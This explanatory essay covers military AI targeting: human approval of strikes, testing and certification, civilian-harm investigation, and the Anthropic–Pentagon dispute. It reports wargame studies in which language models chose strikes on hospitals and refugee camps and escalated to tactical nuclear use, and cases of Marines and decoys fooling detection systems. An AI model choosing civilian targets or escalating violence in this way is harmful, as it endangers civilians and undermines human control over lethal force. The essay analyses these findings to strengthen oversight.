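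Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Its ban on targeting people would apply even if a machine halved the number of wrongful killings. The ICRC can defend this by doubting that such a machine would perform as well in a real war as in trials, which is reasonable, or by arguing that letting a machine decide to kill people violates their dignity, which is more open to dispute. Its proposals might allow the system in the thought experiment if it attacked only tanks and missile launchers, but not if it attacked pickup trucks because of who was driving them.

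In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva ended without an agreement to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), all 128 parties had to agree, and several military powers, including the United States and Russia, did not. The parties instead told a group of experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

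The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Three days after the conference, Mirjana Spoljaric argued in a speech to the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons, and the duties to identify targets and take precautions do apply whatever the weapon. But existing law does not specify how much a person must do before the result counts as that person's decision, which is what the parties disagree about. A treaty that used the word "meaningful" without defining it would not resolve that disagreement either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled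 meaning. The experts may therefore spend much of their two years on definitions.

### What a signature has to involve

Most of these rules assume that a person who approves an attack has decided on it. But approval counts as a decision only if the person could have learned something that would have led them to refuse. It seems that the approval of the Minab strike did not meet that condition.

The ICRC gives the fullest list of requirements. It says users must be able to understand and challenge a system's output, check it against another source, and account for its limits in the conditions at hand. They must also have enough time to deliberate and be able in practice to disregard the output.

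An officer reviewing a suspected missile depot would need to see the image itself, its date, and at least one piece of evidence that the software did not produce. She would also need to know which checks the software had left out. She would have to write down, in her own words, how many civilians she expected the attack to kill and why she thought the target was worth those deaths. Her superiors would have to accept a refusal without punishing her for the delay.

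If a proper review takes ten minutes, one officer can complete six an hour, and a headquarters that wants 60 approved targets an hour needs ten officers. If it has only two, it can either approve at most 12 targets an hour or let the machine decide the other 48 and acknowledge that it is doing so.

A commander can also learn from how often officers reject a system's targets. Suppose 2 percent of the targets a system proposes are invalid and an officer has approved 500 in a row. The chance that all 500 were valid is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. She has almost certainly approved some invalid targets, and the commander should find out whether she lacked the time, evidence or confidence to refuse.

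An officer's approval may be worse than none if she has only 20 seconds per target. It gives the victims no protection, and the people who set that pace can use it to blame her. She becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control.

Where people can't review each target properly, a commander can instead sign off on the limits within which a system may act. For example, she might allow it to attack only radar vehicles, in one stretch of desert, for two hours, and no more than five times. This can be a real decision because she can find out beforehand who else uses that desert and what the system tends to mistake for a radar. If she released the same system over a town for a month, she would have no idea what it would encounter, and an investigator would learn little from her signature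 beyond who had authorized the release.

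## Testing, checking and vouching for a system

An officer who follows a system's advice, or a commander who lets it act within set limits, needs to know how often it is wrong in the conditions they face. Suppliers usually offer an accuracy figure, but it is good evidence only if testers used the same version of the software as the unit, on the same task, with the kind of data the unit will have.

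### How much testing is enough

A system's perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that it is reliable. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* separate trials, its true error rate could still be about 3/*n*, because a system with that error rate would pass the test without a mistake about one time in 20. A system that is right 30 times out of 30 may still be wrong nearly 10 percent of the time. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Near-copies don't count as separate trials, so 3,000 frames from ten videos are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

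Testers can check a system's probabilities by grouping its past predictions by probability and comparing each group with the actual outcomes. If the system gave 200 targets a probability of 97 percent, about six should have turned out to be wrong. The test needs plenty of cases near the top of the scale, because commanders order attacks based on those high probabilities.

The staff need testing as well as the software. The director of an exercise could hide 20 outdated files among 1,000 and count how many the software flags, how many the staff catch and how many end up on the strike list. Such an exercise before the war might have shown Central Command that Maven did not check for old intelligence. A unit can also run new software alongside its existing staff for a few months, without using its results, and compare the two to give the system a local record before anyone relies on it. The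 comparison depends on how well the unit knows the right answers, and it often does not know them for places that nobody has visited.

### New places and enemies who adapt

A system's average test score depends on the mix of cases in the test, and in war the enemy partly determines which cases the system encounters. A system might classify 99 percent of real vehicles correctly but mistake 80 percent of inflatable decoys for real ones. If one object in 100 in the test is a decoy, the system scores about 98 percent. If the enemy puts out enough decoys to make up half of the objects in view, its score falls to about 60 percent.

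In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defense analyst Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a system to detect Marines as they walked around. Eight Marines then tried to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned what a walking person looks like, and it missed the Marines under the box, whom a child would have spotted.

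Moving a system to a new theater can do the same damage even if no enemy interferes. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that judges public mood from posts in one dialect of Arabic and may misread posts in others. An officer who reads no Arabic would not notice the errors. A useful test report would therefore give separate results for each setting, include the results of people hired to fool the system, and clearly mark any condition that nobody tested.

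### What CSET's proposals would catch

The Georgetown center's 2025 report groups the risks of decision-support systems under scope, data and human use. On scope, Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. They also worry about chatbots sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because officers will try them on tasks for which nobody has tested them. Even a tested tool can fail when a different kind of user relies on it. A program that summarizes reports for a trained intelligence officer may mislead a senior commander who lacks the background to notice what the summary left out.

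One worry about data is that a single sensor may send so much material from one area that people and software both rely on it too heavily. Some enemies also hide better than others, so a map of known enemy positions overrepresents those who hide badly. Leaders who expect software to save labor may also cut the staff who would have caught its mistakes.

CSET makes five proposals, all of them about people and organizations rather than technology.

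| Proposal | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Set conditions for using a system, and end its use when they change | A move to a new theater | A change that nobody notices |
| Train operators, and examine those involved in lethal operations | An officer who thinks the software makes a check that it doesn't | A qualified officer with 20 seconds to decide |
| Certify units again and again | A drop in performance after an update or a new enemy tactic | Errors whose outcome nobody learns |
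| Give units a responsible-AI officer | Small faults that each shift dismisses as a fluke | Faults that a commander would rather not report |
| Keep central records of incidents | A rare fault spread across many units | Harm that nobody discovers |

How often a unit repeats its certification affects how long a new problem goes undetected. If the enemy finds a decoy that causes eight extra errors a week, a yearly test will miss the problem for six months on average, or about 200 errors. A monthly test would cut that to about 17. A certificate should also lapse when the supplier changes the model, since the earlier results came from testing different software.

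Of the items on the list, only central records deal well with rare faults. If a fault affects one target in 500, a unit that handles 100 targets has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it. Twenty such units would see about four cases, and somebody reading all the reports might recognize a pattern. Steven Feldstein, the former US official, told O'Connor that the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence that one design flaw can have outsized effects, which is a reason to expect such patterns. Probasco and colleagues want the military to publish some of these reports too. An enemy could learn from them what fools the system, but a report can usually describe the harm without explaining what fooled the system.

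The responsible-AI officer would work much like a unit's safety officer, passing on news about the software and reporting mishaps to a higher authority. Reporting to a higher authority is essential because an officer who could report only to the commander would have to ask the person demanding 60 targets an hour to pause the software.

CSET's list leaves commanders to set their own criteria for continued use and gives no number at which use must stop. A commander in the middle of a campaign will find reasons to carry on. For personnel software, RAND proposed publishing acceptable limits in advance, which would suit targeting even better. For instance, a service could suspend a system for one class of target if checks found more than two wrong identifications in 100. Brian Hudson's essay *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule requiring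 a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause in the middle of a war would have drawbacks, which is a good reason to limit it to the kind of target the system got wrong.

### Language models in simulated wars

Language models are harder to test than image recognition, because staff can ask them almost anything and there is often no agreed right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in a simulated air war. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country picked up to three actions from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on sites with military and civilian uses, such as ports and power plants, and five on plainly civilian targets,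 including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in each of three regions, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

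Llama's average number of civilian strikes, in the second row, is almost four times Gemini's, a gap too large to put down to chance. Gemini's countries attacked civilians in far fewer simulations. But the simulations that had any civilian strikes had roughly five each, whichever model was running them (the second row divided by the first). The Gemini figure is rough because it rests on only five simulations. Still, a buyer who saw only Gemini's average would expect an occasional stray strike, when the real danger was a rare simulation with several.

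The strikes in the simulations also became deadlier over time. Drinkall gave each strike on a dual-use or civilian target an expected death toll based on three past attacks, such as 19 for a port and 210 for a hospital. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testers who asked each model a single question would have missed this increase, so a test should last as long as an officer's working session with the model.

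Drinkall cautions that a menu with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. The models also played governments, whereas a staff would use one as an adviser. The test could also understate the risk, because every target on the menu was labelled correctly. It measured whether a model would choose a target labelled as a hospital, but not whether it would question a file that listed a school as a naval building, which is the mistake that killed the children in Minab.

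*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed more with the details of the scenario. Later models have not been reliably less aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of them. The game was built around increasingly serious nuclear threats, which encourages escalation, so the result is poor evidence of how a model would advise a real staff. It is still a reason to doubt that a more capable model will be more restrained.

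Staffs now have newer models than any of these, and those models might score higher or lower. A service that wants to know how its own model behaves should run the exact version it bought through a scenario, with the service's rules of engagement in the instructions, and have officers play the same scenario for comparison.

### Approval is not a measurement

In September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, as Oliverio reported. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None came from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

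Their point still holds, and it applies to measurement as well as control. If a system proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them invalid, and officers reject ten of the 50 and approve everything else, the approval rate is 99 percent, but the system was right 95 percent of the time. A headquarters that reported the approval rate as accuracy would hide 40 of the 50 errors. If the supplier then trained the next version on what officers had approved, those 40 errors would go into the training data as correct answers.

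A bipartisan House bill would require commanders to verify any AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help when software misreads a picture. It would not have protected the school in Minab if officers had checked the target against the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, because that entry had been typed in by hand and would have counted as a source that does not use AI. The bill would do more good if it required a second source that is recent and independent of the first, whether or not it uses AI.

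### Finding out what a strike did

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies how a staff already works can make the same mistakes faster. He argues that a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse unless someone assesses the results.

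He overstates it a little, because a check after a strike comes too late for the first family killed by mistake, and some errors are too grave to make even once for the sake of learning. But he is right about learning, because a test shows how a system performs on cases whose answers the testers already know, while in war people have to search the rubble to find out whether the system was right.

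A force that had carried out 1,000 strikes could pick 100 at random and investigate each one fully. Investigating only the strikes that draw complaints would give a misleading picture, because some strikes leave nobody to complain. Every strike file should contain an estimate of civilian deaths. If the estimates for the 100 sampled strikes add up to 30 and investigators find 90 civilians dead, the commander knows that the estimates are about a third of the real number and can correct for it the next day. The investigations would be slow and sometimes dangerous, and in enemy territory investigators might have to rely on satellite images, hospital records and local witnesses. They would also need to know which strikes had used AI, and the US military has not always kept track of this.

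The Pentagon has instead been reducing its capacity to track and investigate civilian harm. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) relays The Intercept's finding that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon also stopped developing a database of civilian harm incidents, and the center's remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike. When Airwars tried to give evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which has directed strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to handle such reports.

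Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir's changes to Maven after Minab suggest that suppliers can build such features quickly once a customer wants them.

### Who vouches for a system

The people who know a system best usually have the most to gain from its success. The supplier wants to sell it, and the office that runs the program wants to keep its budget. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that advanced AI can sift through large datasets faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately, but that even the best image recognition is useless in a broken workflow. Both claims are plausible, and the second is a good reason to test the whole workflow. But a commander needs an error rate to set a threshold, and "often more accurately" doesn't provide one.

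Independent testers have less reason to be generous. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office, now called the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee how the services test their own weapons. *MIT Technology Review* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He said that an internal review had found redundant work there. The services' own testers run most of the trials, so the amount of testing may not fall by half, but fewer people will be in a position to tell a service that a trial was too easy, just as the services are buying software that can change every month.

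Rules can replace some of that independence, but only if they last. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes an expert, Tsotniashvili, who warns that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise the department's directives without asking Congress. A testing requirement written into law would be harder to drop when a test became inconvenient.

A commander needs to know whether anyone who signed the test report was free to conclude that the system had failed. If only the supplier and the program office signed it, the unit should treat the stated accuracy as unverified and run its own trial.

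### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 Anthropic went to court over how far the military could use its model Claude. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused the day before. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The Pentagon made a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). US forces reportedly used Claude in the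 strikes on Iran, even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic (Angelo, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, 2026).

The Pentagon argues that the law and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. On this view, a company that can forbid a lawful use has a say in military operations that voters did not give it, and a commander cannot base plans on a tool that its maker might restrict or change. The department also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

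Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also argues that the government punished it for saying no. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's warning that other US companies could be punished the same way if they refuse a Pentagon demand.

The courts have split. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's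 ability to influence its models, according to the law firm. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

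These rulings are about procurement law and free speech, so a commander can't learn from them whether Claude is fit for a given task. Tests could confirm or refute Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons. The limit on surveillance is different, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, and no test can settle who should be allowed to forbid it.

A supplier's warning about its own product is valuable evidence because it costs the supplier sales, and companies that fear punishment will have a reason to withhold such warnings. The Pentagon is also right that a supplier's power to alter a model is a risk, though the risk exists with every supplier. A contract could deal with much of it by locking in the version that testers approved and requiring notice before any change.

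### What waiting costs

Too much caution can also kill people. If a system would prevent mistaken strikes, those strikes continue while the military tests it, and soldiers may die because they didn't get a warning the software could have given. Commanders are used to acting on incomplete information. Probasco and colleagues mention General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40 percent of the information but will often be too late if he waits for more than 70 percent.

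In his "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, Hegseth asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In March the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget and makes it harder for any service to do without it. Hegseth told senators in the spring that the United States "absolutely" had to stay ahead, and that AI gave it an advantage in targeting, among many other things (Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Testers can run thousands of automated tests on a model in 30 days, but they need much longer to learn how tired officers will use it.

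Whether leaders should wait for a test before using a new system depends on how long the test takes and how soon they would notice a bad system in use. Suppose a force carries out 500 strikes a month for two years, and ten in every 1,000 hit civilians by mistake. A new system has an 80 percent chance of cutting that rate to six in every 1,000 and a 20 percent chance of raising it to 20.

| Policy | Mistaken strikes avoided over two years, on average |
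|---|---|
| Use the system now and never check | 14 |
| Test for 18 months, then use it only if it is better | 10 |
| Test for six months, then use it only if it is better | 29 |
| Use it now, investigate strikes, and withdraw it after three months if it is worse | 35 |

In this example, an 18-month test gives a worse result than no test, so the advocates of speed are right that slow testing can lead to more deaths. But the best result comes from using the system early and investigating its strikes. The example favors this policy by assuming that the number of strikes stays the same and that investigators can recognize a bad system within three months, which they could not do for a weapon that is seldom fired. If the system were worse, about 15 more strikes would hit civilians before anyone withdrew it, and those civilians would never have agreed to take part in a trial.

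Using a system early therefore takes more investigators than testing it slowly first. The Pentagon has sped up adoption while cutting the staff who study civilian harm, which brings it closer to using systems without ever checking them.
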